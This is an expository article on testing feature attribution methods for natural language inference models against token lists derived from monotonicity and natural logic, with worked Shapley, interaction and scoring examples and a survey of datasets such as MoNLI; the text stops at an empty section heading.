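# Using formal semantics to test feature attribution methods

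## Entailment, monotonicity and attribution scores

Feature attribution techniques explain what a machine-learning model did with one input. For a language model, the input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attribution method scores each token's contribution to the output. Engineers use these scores to debug models and to detect when they rely on accidental cues. Formal semantics, the mathematical study of meaning in language, includes the study of when one sentence follows from another. For a well-understood class of sentence pairs, it also identifies which words the inference depends on. A tester can list those words before the test as the tokens that a correct attribution should mark.

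Attribution scores are hard to check because the correct scores are usually unknown. A score of 0.4 on the word "not", for example, is a claim about how much that word contributed to a model's output. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) shows the maps that nine popular methods produced for one photograph of a bird, and the maps differ widely. If only one attribution can be correct, some of those methods must be wrong, but we can't tell which from the photograph.

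### Natural language inference

In natural language inference (NLI), a person or model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels. The premise entails the hypothesis when the hypothesis is true in every situation the premise describes. It contradicts the hypothesis when it entails the hypothesis's negation. Otherwise the pair is neutral, which MacCartney and Manning (2009) call "compatibility" in *An extended model of natural logic*. For example, "Some poodles bark" entails "Some dogs bark", contradicts "No dogs bark" and is neutral towards "Most dogs bark". Some tests merge contradiction and neutral into a single label, non-entailment.

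Many everyday inferences need knowledge of the world. *Recent Progress on Monotonicity* (Icard and Moss, 2014) gives an example in which a reader learns that a floor is made of teflon and coated with motor oil, and concludes that it is slippery. No semantic theory will list the words responsible for that conclusion. Other inferences need only the meanings of a few function words and a fact about vocabulary, such as that poodles are dogs. Monotonicity is one of the most regular patterns among these inferences.

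### Monotonicity

Monotonicity describes how replacing a word in a sentence with a more general or more specific one affects whether the sentence is true. Three sentences about dogs show the possibilities, where A is the set of dogs and B is the set of things that bark.

"Some dogs bark" is true when the set of dogs and the set of things that bark have at least one member in common. If we replace "dogs" with "animals", the sentence stays true, because a dog that barks is also an animal that barks. Replacing it with "poodles" may make the sentence false, since the only dogs that bark may be terriers. The position of "dogs" is therefore called upward monotone, meaning that replacing the word there with a more general one preserves truth.

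"No dogs bark" is true when the set of dogs and the set of things that bark have no member in common. If no dogs bark, then no poodles bark, but "No animals bark" does not follow, because seals may still bark. The position of "dogs" is downward monotone, meaning that replacing the word with a more specific one preserves truth.

Monotonicity is a property of positions in a sentence, not of the sentence as a whole. "Most dogs bark" is true when more dogs bark than don't. If there are ten dogs, six of them bark, and the four silent ones are the only poodles, then "Most dogs bark" is true but "Most poodles bark" is false. If there are also twenty silent cats, "Most animals bark" is false too. The position of "dogs" is non-monotone, because replacing the word with a more specific or more general one can make a true sentence false. The position of "bark" behaves differently, as van Benthem (2007)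 points out in *A Brief History of Natural Logic*: if most dogs bark, then most dogs make a noise.

The words that fix the monotonicity of the positions around them are operators. Icard and Moss give the profiles of the common ones:

| Operator | Position of "dogs" | Position of "bark" |
|---|---|---|
| some, at least n | upward | upward |
| no, at most n | downward | downward |
| every | downward | upward |
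| not every | upward | downward |
| most | non-monotone | upward |
| exactly n | non-monotone | non-monotone |

"Few" is missing from the table because semanticists disagree about it. Icard and Moss mark its first position as non-monotone, while Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019), in *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, list it as downward in both positions. Both can be right, because "few" has more than one reading. If "few dogs" means a small number of dogs, then "few dogs bark" entails "few poodles bark". If it means a small share of the dogs, the entailment fails, because most poodles may bark even when most dogs don't. Anyone who uses the theory to write known answers has to choose a reading, and some of the answers will depend on that choice.

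The general definition concerns functions between ordered sets. A function $f$ is upward monotone if

$$a \leq b \ \text{ implies } \ f(a) \leq f(b),$$

and downward monotone (Icard and Moss use the word "antitone") if

$$a \leq b \ \text{ implies } \ f(b) \leq f(a).$$

The order on nouns is set inclusion, so poodles ≤ dogs ≤ animals, and the order on sentences is entailment. Let $f(X)$ be the sentence "Some X bark". Since poodles ≤ dogs and $f$ is upward monotone, $f(\text{poodles}) \leq f(\text{dogs})$, meaning "Some poodles bark" entails "Some dogs bark". With "No X bark" the inequality reverses, so "No dogs bark" entails "No poodles bark".

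Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models*, consider a premise and hypothesis made by filling the same gap in a sentence with two different phrases. The label depends only on the monotonicity of the gap and the lexical relation between the phrases, meaning which one is more general. In an upward monotone gap, replacing the premise's phrase with a more general one gives entailment, and replacing it with a more specific one gives non-entailment. In a downward monotone gap, these labels are reversed.

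Real sentences nest operators inside one another, and two downward operators cancel. If $f$ and $g$ are both downward and $a \leq b$, then $g(b) \leq g(a)$, and applying $f$ reverses the order again to give $f(g(a)) \leq f(g(b))$. MacCartney and Manning illustrate this with "Nobody can enter without pants". Pants are a kind of clothes and "without" is downward, so being without clothes entails being without pants. "Can" preserves this order and "nobody" reverses it, so "Nobody can enter without pants" entails "Nobody can enter without clothes". Signs combine as in multiplication, where two minuses make a plus, but if any operator on the path from the whole sentence down to the word is non-monotone, the word has no sign, whatever the other operators are.

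That path depends on the grammatical analysis, and a sentence can have more than one. Van Benthem's example is "No mortal man can slay every dragon". On the ordinary reading, "dragon" lies under both "every" and "no", so the two reversals cancel and the sentence implies that no mortal man can slay every animal. On a strained second reading, each dragon is such that no mortal man can slay it. "Every dragon" is then outside the scope of "no", which leaves one reversal, so the position is downward and the same sentence has a different known answer.

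### Where natural logic came from

A system that computes entailment in this way, without translating sentences into a formal language, is called a natural logic. The idea of replacing predicates with wider or narrower ones goes back to Aristotle's syllogisms, and the medieval scholastics developed it into a doctrine of which terms in a sentence are "distributed". The modern programme dates from the 1980s, when van Benthem proposed that natural language has modules of inference that operate on its surface form, and gave the procedure for marking each word with a plus or a minus. Sánchez Valencia developed the proposal into a calculus in his thesis, *Studies on Natural Logic and Categorial Grammar* (1991), which van Benthem supervised.

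*Natural Logic for Textual Inference* (MacCartney and Manning, 2007) presented the first computational model of natural logic for judging whether one text follows from another. Their 2009 paper added exclusion between concepts, which monotonicity does not handle. Monotonicity covers only inclusion, so it cannot license the step from "Stimpy is a cat" to "Stimpy is not a poodle". The paper replaced the single ordering with seven relations, including equivalence, forward and reverse entailment, and two kinds of exclusion, and gave rules for carrying each relation up through a sentence. Their program, NatLog, reached 70% accuracy on the single-premise problems in FraCaS, a test suite that semanticists had built, and missed only one problem in the section on quantifiers. Icard and Moss then supplied exact type systems and a completeness result for the monotonicity part. For testing attributions,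 monotonicity alone separates entailment from non-entailment, but a known answer for contradiction also requires the exclusion relations.

### How attribution methods compute their scores

Let $f(x)$ be the model output being explained, such as the score an NLI model gives the label "entailment", and let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the input tokens. An attribution is a list of numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$, one for each token. Most methods also need an attribution baseline $b$, a reference input that represents the absence of information, such as a row of blank or padding tokens. The formulas below follow Deng and colleagues. In practice, each token enters the model as a long vector, and gradient-based methods combine the results for the vector's components into one score.

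The simplest score is the gradient,

$$a_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

which measures how fast the output changes when the token's representation moves by a tiny amount. Gradient times input multiplies that sensitivity by the size of what is there, $a_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - b_i)$, usually with a baseline of zero.

Both look only at the immediate neighbourhood of the input. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

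$$a_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b + t(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

The scores then add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, the whole difference that the input made.

Occlusion needs no gradients. Replace one token by its baseline value, run the model again, and take the drop in output as the token's score. Its weakness is that it removes tokens only one at a time, with everything else in place. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with this by averaging over every set $S$ of other tokens that might be present:

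$$a_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S)\big],$$

where $F(S)$ is the output when only the tokens in $S$ keep their values. The sum has $2^{n-1}$ terms for each token, so for inputs of any length people estimate it by sampling.

LIME makes many copies of the input, each with some tokens missing, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. Each token's score is its coefficient in the linear model.

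Relevance propagation, or decomposition, divides the output among the units of the network, working back one layer at a time, $a^{(l-1)} = M^{(l)} a^{(l)}$, where the matrix $M^{(l)}$ contains the rule for how each unit divides its share among the units that fed it. The best-known versions, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT, use different rules. The families of methods overlap. In a network whose activation function is ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, the common variant LRP-ε gives the same scores as gradient times input. Some studies directly use a transformer's attention weights, the numbers that govern how it mixes information between tokens, as attribution scores.

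A small calculation shows how much these definitions can differ. Suppose the input contains two words, each coded as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the baseline contains neither. In the first column below, the output is 1 only if both words are present, $f = x_1x_2$. In the second, it is 1 if at least one is present, $f = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$. Both functions are symmetric in the two words, so the words get equal scores.

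| Method | Both words needed | Either word enough |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient; gradient times input | 1 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| LIME, equal weights, with a constant term | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| LIME, equal weights, without one | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Relevance propagation has no row because its scores depend on which network computes the function. Occlusion gives both words a score of zero in the second column because either word alone is enough to produce the output, while integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same scores for both functions. The scores in all these rows are calculated correctly. They disagree because of feature interaction, the part of an output that depends on two inputs jointly and can't be assigned to either one alone. Deng and colleagues report a proof that fourteen methods, including integrated gradients,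 occlusion, Shapley values and several kinds of relevance propagation, can all be written as weighted sums of individual effects and interaction effects, with weights that differ between methods. This matters for entailment because the label depends on the operator and the swapped words together.

An axiomatic justification does not settle the matter either. The Shapley value is the only method that satisfies one list of reasonable axioms, and integrated gradients is the only one that satisfies a similar list for smooth functions. But for $f = x_1x_2^2$, with the same input and baseline as before, the Shapley value gives the two words 1/2 each, while integrated gradients gives them 1/3 and 2/3.

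### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model computed, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. For example, an NLI model might answer "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "not", ignoring the premise. An attribution that puts all its weight on "not" is then faithful, though a reader may think it absurd. One that spreads the weight over the matching nouns in the two sentences is plausible but unfaithful.

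Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured the correlation between the faithfulness of attributions and their overlap with human markings in e-SNLI, an NLI dataset in which people marked the words that justified each label. Across three language models, the correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value. This is evidence against using human agreement as a stand-in for faithfulness. It is weaker evidence that the two are unrelated in principle, because a noisy measure of faithfulness would also produce a correlation near zero, and the paper gives reasons to think the measure is far from stable.

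### Perturbation tests and their settings

Researchers usually measure faithfulness by perturbation. They keep only the tokens with the highest scores and check whether the model's prediction stays the same (sufficiency), or remove those tokens and check whether it changes (comprehensiveness). Interfering with tokens that mattered should affect the prediction, but the output may also change simply because a sentence missing four fifths of its words is unlike anything in the model's training data.

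Basu and Chakraborty's framework controls for part of this by comparing each attribution with random choices of equally many tokens. They kept the top 20% of tokens and computed what fraction of the prediction signal remained,

$$\frac{s(\text{kept tokens}) - s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full input}) - s(\text{empty input})},$$

where $s$ is the model's score for its prediction. They then did the same for 50 random sets. The share of random sets that the attribution beats is its win rate, and 50% is chance level. They ran this on seven open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and removed the other tokens in two ways, by deleting them or by filling their places with text from other examples.

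The ranking of attribution methods could depend on how tokens were removed. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention weights had a win rate of 86.4% under deletion but 42.6% under infilling, which is worse than chance. Gradient scores on the same task barely moved, from 83.7% to 83.4%, so attention looks slightly better than gradients under deletion and much worse under infilling. This was the most extreme case. Over the 21 combinations of model and short-text dataset that Basu and Chakraborty tested with attention, the median gap between the two procedures was only 1.7 points, and for Qwen 2.5 on e-SNLI they agreed almost exactly. On long film reviews, infilling mostly gave the higher rates. The comparison with random tokens also showed that the attribution did worse than chance in 18 of 56 English configurations under deletion, which is not visible from raw scores.

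Which method does better also depends on how many tokens are kept. For GPT-2 on German sentiment data, gradient scores beat attention by 54.5% to 47.2% when Basu and Chakraborty kept the top 10% of tokens. When they kept half, attention led by 66.6% to 42.0%.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a related fault in two "soft" metrics that other researchers had designed to avoid drastic deletions. These metrics keep each token with a probability equal to its attribution score and blank it out otherwise, so a method that assigns higher scores keeps more of the text. On film reviews with a Llama model, the common gradient-based methods kept about 18 to 21 words on average, while random scores kept 80. As expected, the random scores did better on sufficiency, at 0.132 against 0.086 to 0.089 for the gradient-based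 methods.

Huang and Chan's remedy is to raise every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each attribution so that the average keeping probability equals a common target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

Huang and Chan then compared methods at the same $\pi$ and repeated the comparison over the whole range. With this correction, random scores fell to last place on average sufficiency for both models, as one would hope. On average comprehensiveness, they still beat at least two published methods for each model. Most methods beat random scoring only when $\pi$ was above one half, and Huang and Chan could not say whether the methods had ranked the top words wrongly or the models needed more context.

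Repairs of this kind make the comparison fairer, but a perturbation test still judges an attribution by the model's behaviour on artificial inputs, and someone has to decide how to make those inputs. When the correct answer is known, the tester can score an attribution by comparing it with a list of tokens, without deleting or infilling any tokens. Monotonicity supplies many such lists, since the theory covers any noun and any nesting of operators.

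The lists also have a serious weakness. Semantics determines which words decide whether one sentence entails another, but not which words a given model used. If a model gets the right label for the wrong reason, a faithful attribution should differ from the semantic answer. Rozanova and colleagues describe NLI models, trained on the standard benchmarks of the time, that treated nearly every position as upward and so routinely gave the wrong label in downward positions. For such a model, a faithful method would give the word "no" a score close to zero, and anyone checking that score against the semantic answer would count it as an error.

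## How a semantic theory fixes the answer for each token

### The label table and the decisive tokens

When a premise and hypothesis differ in a single word or phrase, the label is a function of the position's monotonicity and the lexical relation between the two words. Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, set this function out as a table. With non-monotone positions included, it is:

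| Position | Hypothesis word is more general | Hypothesis word is more specific | Words are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | entailment | non-entailment | non-entailment |
| Downward | non-entailment | entailment | non-entailment |
| Non-monotone | non-entailment | non-entailment | non-entailment |

"Computer" and "pomegranate" would fall in the last column. In the bottom row, "non-entailment" means that the form of the sentences doesn't guarantee the inference. Whether the form guarantees an inference doesn't depend on the subject matter. *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI* (Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) notes that "I did not swim in a person" still entails the version with "an Irishman" in place of "a person", even though both sentences are odd.

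*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) has a more ordinary example, slightly shortened here. The premise is "The children are not holding plants" and the hypothesis is "The children are not holding flowers". "Not" makes the position downward, and flowers are a kind of plant, so the table gives entailment.

To find the decisive tokens, meaning the words whose replacement would change the label, we can try some replacements:

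- If we delete "not" from both sentences, the entailment fails, because children who are holding plants may be holding ferns.
- If we replace "plants" with "roses", it fails again, because children who are not holding roses may be holding tulips.
- If we replace "flowers" with "objects", it fails because the children may be holding toys.
- If we replace "children" with "farmers" in both sentences, or "holding" with "watering", the entailment survives.

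The decisive tokens are therefore "plants", "flowers" and both occurrences of "not". A token is decisive if at least one replacement changes the label, even if others do not. For example, replacing "plants" with "objects" in the premise does not change the label.

This derivation relied on two choices that don't follow from the table. One was to change "children" in both sentences at once. If we change it to "girls" in the premise only, the entailment fails, since the boys may be holding flowers. By that stricter test, "children" and "holding" are decisive too, and the list of decisive words covers nearly every content word in the pair. The choice matters in practice because occlusion removes one token at a time, from one sentence. An attribution that gives "children" some weight because it matches across the sentences may be accurate, and the tester has to decide whether to count it as a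 mistake.

The other choice was to use only replacements that preserve the monotonicity of the position, except when testing "not" itself. "No children are not holding plants" means that every child is holding plants, which doesn't entail that every child is holding flowers. Replacing "the" with "no" therefore changes the label, so an unrestricted test would count even "the" as decisive. A workable rule is to replace content words only with words that have the same effect on monotonicity, and to test an operator by deleting it or replacing it with an upward one such as "some". This rule removes "the" from the list of decisive tokens but keeps "not".

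The same rule handles nested operators. The 2024 paper by Rozanova and colleagues includes the test sentence "You can't live without fruit", which doesn't entail "You can't live without strawberries". "Can't" and "without" each reverse the direction of entailment, so together they cancel and leave the position upward. If we change "can't" to "can", or "without" to "with", one reversal remains and the entailment holds. Both operators are therefore decisive, as are "fruit" and "strawberries".

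### Why one score per token may not be enough

A list of decisive tokens leaves out how the tokens work together. In the plants example, the label depends on two yes-or-no features: whether the sentences contain "not", and whether the hypothesis has the more general word of the pair. Entailment holds when exactly one of the answers is yes. This function is an exclusive-or. If $n$ and $g$ stand for the two features, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, then

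$$f(n, g) = n + g - 2ng.$$

The example has $n = 1$ and $g = 0$, so $f = 1$. Neither feature predicts the label by itself. Pairs with and without negation may or may not be entailments, depending on the direction of the words.

Suppose a model has learned this rule perfectly and outputs 1 for entailment and 0 for non-entailment. We can work out its Shapley values by hand if we treat the two occurrences of "not" as one feature and the word pair as another. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) defines a feature's Shapley value as the average change it makes to the output when the features are added in random order, and two features can be added in only two orders.

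Suppose the attribution baseline removes "not" and reverses the word pair. The baseline input is "The children are holding flowers", followed by "The children are holding plants". The first sentence entails the second, so the output starts at 1. Adding "not" first lowers the output to 0, and restoring the pair's original order raises it back to 1. Restoring the pair first also lowers the output to 0, and adding "not" raises it back to 1. Each feature contributes −1 when added first and +1 when added second, so both Shapley values are 0.

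The interaction, however, is 2. Adding "not" changes the output by +1 when the words are in their original order and by −1 when they are reversed, and the interaction is the difference between these two effects.

If the baseline removes only "not", the word pair is the same in the baseline and the input, so it can't receive any credit. Negation scores 1 and the pair scores 0. A baseline that reverses only the pair gives the opposite result.

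A third approach is to average the output evenly over both values of any missing feature. The average is 1/2 when one or both features are missing, and 1 when both are known. The feature added second therefore gets the whole increase of 1/2, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.25.

| What replaces a missing feature | Score of "not" | Score of word pair | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
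| "Not" removed, pair reversed | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| "Not" removed, pair unchanged | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Not" unchanged, pair reversed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average over both values | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

All four rows are correct Shapley values for the same model on the same input. A tester who expects high scores on both "not" and the nouns would fail the first three, although the model follows the semantic theory exactly. Even the last row is ambiguous, because a model in which "not" and the word pair each added 0.25 independently would get the same two scores, yet the effect of "not" in that model would not depend on word order. One score per token may not be able to express the semantic answer, whatever method produces the scores.

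One remedy is to report interactions as well, but this has its own problems. *Faith-Shap* (2022) describes one in the Shapley interaction index, the standard extension of Shapley values to groups of features. The single scores already add up to the whole change in output, so adding the interactions overshoots it. In the last row of the table, the two single scores account for the full rise in output from 0.5 to 1, and the interaction adds another 0.5.

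Nested operators cause a further difficulty. "You can't live without fruit" has three features that each reverse the label: "can't", "without" and the direction of the word pair. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) analyses this kind of three-way exclusive-or. Averaging over any one input leaves a constant, so knowing two of the three features doesn't help predict the label. Yet the Shapley interaction index gives every pair of features a score of plus or minus 1/4. A reader could conclude that "can't" and "without" jointly favour one label, when they favour neither until the direction of the word pair is known.

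Individual scores also shrink as the number of features grows. With even averaging, only the last feature to enter changes the output, so each feature in an exclusive-or of $k$ features gets a score of $1/(2k)$ in absolute value, which is 1/4 for two features and 1/6 for three. "Not" therefore gets a smaller score in a sentence with more operators, although removing it still reverses the label.

### The gap between the task and the model

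The model discussed so far was imaginary and followed the theory. The main objection to using semantic answers is that a real model may reach the right label in another way. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its correctness, which is whether it gives a sound argument for the answer. The decisive tokens are a standard of correctness, and they can be used to test faithfulness only if the model solves the task the way the theory does.

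Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*. They trained a model that correctly answered 65.7% of multiple-choice questions about a passage, then replaced every question with an empty string. The model kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases, and its confidence usually fell by less than 0.1. A person would say the question words are essential, but an attribution that gave them low scores would often have been faithful to this model. The experiment shows that we can't infer what a model needs from what a person needs. It doesn't prove that the model ignored the questions when it had them, because two sources of evidence can each be enough for the same answer.

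For entailment, Rozanova and colleagues draw a causal diagram of the routes from the sentences to the model's prediction. On the desired routes, the model combines the monotonicity of the position with the relation between the words. It might also respond to surface wording that happened to correlate with a label in its training data, or to monotonicity alone, for instance by answering "non-entailment" in every downward position. To use the semantic answer, a tester has to rule out these other routes. Accuracy, generalisation and causal evidence each exclude some of them.

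A model must first be accurate in every cell of the label table. An overall average can hide near-total failure in one row. For example, Geiger and colleagues found that a version of the language model BERT was 94.4% accurate without negation and 2.2% accurate with it.

High accuracy in every cell is still not enough because, as Geiger and colleagues point out, a model could memorise a label for each word pair with and without negation. It would then pass any test that reuses the word pairs from its training data, without working out which word is more general. Such a model might still use the same tokens as the theory, but a model with a simpler shortcut would not. For example, if "flowers" is only ever paired with more general words in the data, a model can infer the direction from finding "flowers" in the hypothesis, without using "plants".

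Testing on new words rules out much of this. Geiger and colleagues split their negated items so that no swapped word in the test set appeared in the negated training items. A model then has to apply the reversal to words it hasn't seen under negation. They still regard success on this test as weak evidence, because a model that generalises need not have any particular internal structure.

The list of decisive tokens can include a token that a fully accurate model ignores, as the paper's own algorithm for the task shows. The algorithm finds the lexical relation between the two words, checks whether the example contains "not", and reverses the relation if it does. In the paper's dataset, "not" appears in both sentences or in neither, so a model could check only the premise for "not" and still get every item right, including items with new words. A faithful attribution for this model would give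 the hypothesis's "not" a score of zero, even though that token is on the list.

The tester still needs causal evidence, which comes from changing the internal state that supposedly carries the lexical relation and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. If the model passes all of these tests, a mismatch between its attribution and the decisive tokens is evidence against the attribution method. Otherwise, the mismatch could be due to either the method or the model.

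Some researchers avoid the problem by designing the data so that other routes don't lead to the answer. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) does this for images, using computer-generated scenes of simple objects on a plain grey surface, where the background carries no information about the answer. Photographs are risky for such tests because models use the background. Some models, for example, fail to recognise a cow on a beach or detect sheep on an empty green hillside.

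In text, a tester can plant artificial cue words that determine the label. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) do this in *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"* and run two checks. A model trained with the cues should be almost 100% accurate on a test set where the cues give the label, and a model trained without them should be at chance on it. Together these results show that the first model relies on the cues, since nothing else in the test set predicts the label. The second check is hard to repeat for entailment, because "not" and "flowers" are ordinary words that appear many times in any language model's training data, so there is no comparable model that has never learned from them.

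### When several explanations are correct

Even complete knowledge of a model may not determine a single explanation. Camburu shows this with a toy program that rates film reviews. It returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good". Otherwise it returns 0.7 if the review contains "nice", 0.6 if it contains "good", and 0 if it contains none of these. For "The movie was good, it was actually nice", the program returns 0.7.

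One reasonable explanation is that only "nice" mattered, since the program returns 0.7 for that word alone. This makes "nice" a minimal sufficient subset, the smallest set of words that produces the same output without the rest. The Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good", because "good" would have produced 0.6 if "nice" had been missing. The two explanations differ more on "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good". The minimal sufficient subset is "very" and "good", but "nice", which is not in that subset, has a Shapley value of 0.367, about three times that of "very". The program's code shows that both explanations are accurate. The minimal sufficient subset describes how the program handles this input, while the Shapley values also take into account versions of the input that lack some words.

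The plants example has the same ambiguity. For a model that checks whether either sentence contains "not", either "not" is enough on its own, so there are two minimal sufficient subsets. Occlusion would give each "not" a score of zero, because removing one leaves the other in place. A fair test should treat the two as a group and accept either.

The choice of baseline also affects minimal sufficient subsets. If the baseline removes "not" and reverses the word pair, its label is already entailment. The model gives the right output with none of the original features restored, so the minimal sufficient subset is by definition empty, which is absurd as an explanation of the entailment.

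### Proofs as a richer known answer

In *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations*, Abzianidze (2023) argues that highlighted words are only part of an explanation. In one example, the premise is about drugs that "slow down or halt Alzheimer's disease" and the hypothesis is that drugs treat it. Highlighting "slow down", "halt" and "treated" identifies the right words but omits the fact that slowing a disease and halting it are both ways of treating it.

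Abzianidze proposes using proofs from LangPro, a theorem prover for natural logic, as the known answers. LangPro uses the tableau method, which proves an entailment by searching for a counterexample (a situation where the premise is true and the hypothesis is false) and failing to find one. In the plants example, if the hypothesis "The children are not holding flowers" is false, the children are holding flowers. Flowers are plants, so they are holding plants, which contradicts the premise. There is therefore no counterexample, and the entailment holds.

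The proof records information that the token list can't. The "not" in the hypothesis turns a false sentence into a true statement about flowers, while the "not" in the premise supplies the final contradiction. The fact about flowers connects the two. When a sentence contains "or", the search splits into branches, and each must end in a contradiction.

Abzianidze describes four grades of explanation that a tester could extract from such proofs. He illustrates them with "Many birds hover high", which contradicts "Few birds fly":

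- **Lexical relations.** Hovering is a kind of flying, and "many" and "few" exclude each other.
- **Lexical relations and rules.** The explanation also lists which inference rules the proof used, and how often.
- **Unlabelled proof.** The explanation gives the tree of steps without naming the rules.
- **Complete proof.** The explanation gives the tree with every rule named.

The second grade is necessary because some entailments don't depend on any lexical relation. "Not all birds fly" entails "Some bird does not fly" because of the operators alone, so a list of the lexical relations behind this entailment would be empty.

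*MonaLog* (2019) describes a lighter system in which a proof is a sequence of edits that turns the premise into the hypothesis. An arrow on each token shows whether a more general or a more specific phrase may replace it. In "All schoolgirls are on the train", "schoolgirls" has a downward arrow, so the system may replace it with the more specific "happy schoolgirls". The plants example needs only one edit.

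Proofs have limits as known answers. A neutral pair has no proof, since there is nothing to prove, and Abzianidze leaves open how to explain such pairs. His framework doesn't yet cover counting or comparatives. LangPro correctly labels 84% of the pairs in SICK, a standard NLI dataset, so some inferences that people accept will have no proof. A tester also can't compare a proof directly with an attribution, because a list of token scores can't represent relations or steps. Abzianidze intends the proofs mainly for models that produce explanations themselves. To test token scores, a tester has to reduce the proof to a list of words, which discards the relations and steps.

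### Scoring an attribution against the known answer

Once the list exists, the tester still has to turn the comparison into a number. The common measures can disagree even on one short sentence. Take "Children are not holding plants", with "not" and "plants" as the known answer, and two invented attributions:

| Word | In known answer | Attribution A | Attribution B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | no | 0.15 | 0.10 |
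| are | no | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| not | yes | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| holding | no | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| plants | yes | 0.12 | 0.27 |

Bastings and colleagues use top-$k$ precision, the fraction of the $k$ highest-scoring tokens that are in the known answer, where $k$ is the number of tokens in that answer. Here $k$ is 2, and both attributions have "not" and "holding" in their top two, so both get 1/2. They also measure how far down the ranking one has to go to find every token in the known answer, which is four tokens for A and three for B.

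Mean reciprocal rank depends only on the rank of the first known token. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, divide one by that rank and average the results over all sentences. "Not" comes first in A and second in B, so the reciprocal ranks are 1 and 1/2.

Average precision takes every known token into account. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, use it for NLI. The tester goes down the ranking, works out the precision at each known token and averages the results. In A the known tokens are at ranks 1 and 4, which gives

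$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{1} + \tfrac{2}{4}\right) = 0.75.$$

In B they are at ranks 2 and 3, which gives $\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{2}{3}\right) \approx 0.58$.

The share of total score, which Arras and colleagues call relevance mass accuracy, uses the scores themselves instead of their order. It divides the sum of the known tokens' scores by the sum of all tokens' scores, so A gets 0.47 and B gets 0.55.

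| Measure | A | B | Random order, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-2 precision | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Words read to find both (lower is better) | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Average precision | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Share of total score | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

A does better on reciprocal rank and average precision, B does better on share of total score and number of words read, and they tie on precision. Reciprocal rank is a poor fit for monotonicity because the label depends on both "not" and "plants", yet an attribution that ranks "not" first gets a perfect score even if it ranks "plants" last. In a five-word sentence, a random order averages 0.64 on reciprocal rank, so B's 0.50 is worse than chance. Chance levels fall as sentences get longer, so raw scores from datasets with different sentence lengths aren't comparable.

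Negative scores can cancel positive ones and push the share of total score above 1 or below 0, so the tester also has to take absolute values or keep only the positive scores. If all the scores are zero, as in the first row of the Shapley table, every token ties for first place and the share of total score is zero divided by zero.

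## The monotonicity datasets

Four English datasets provide large numbers of labelled sentence pairs based on the theory: MoNLI (Monotonicity NLI), MED (the Monotonicity Entailment Dataset), HELP and MQNLI (Multiply Quantified NLI). They were built to train and test NLI models rather than to check attributions, so a tester has to work out the decisive tokens from how each item was constructed. This takes a few lines of code for MoNLI and considerable judgement for MED. Model accuracy also matters, because the semantic answer is a fair standard only for a model that gets the labels right.

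### One noun swapped, with and without "not"

MoNLI has the simplest items. Geiger and colleagues made them by hand from sentences in SNLI, a large NLI dataset written by crowd workers. They took a random sentence, chose a noun in it and looked up more general and more specific nouns in WordNet, a database of relations between words. They used a replacement only if it occurred in SNLI's training data and the new sentence was natural. The plants and flowers example comes from this procedure. Each pair of sentences gives an entailment item in one direction and a neutral item in the other.

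MoNLI has 2,678 items. In 1,202 the swapped noun is under "not", and in the other 1,476 no downward operator affects it. A program can list the decisive tokens, which are the word that differs between the two sentences and, where it occurs, both copies of "not". Since "not" is the only downward operator in the dataset, we can only assume that a good score would carry over to "few" or "without".

### More operators and freer wording

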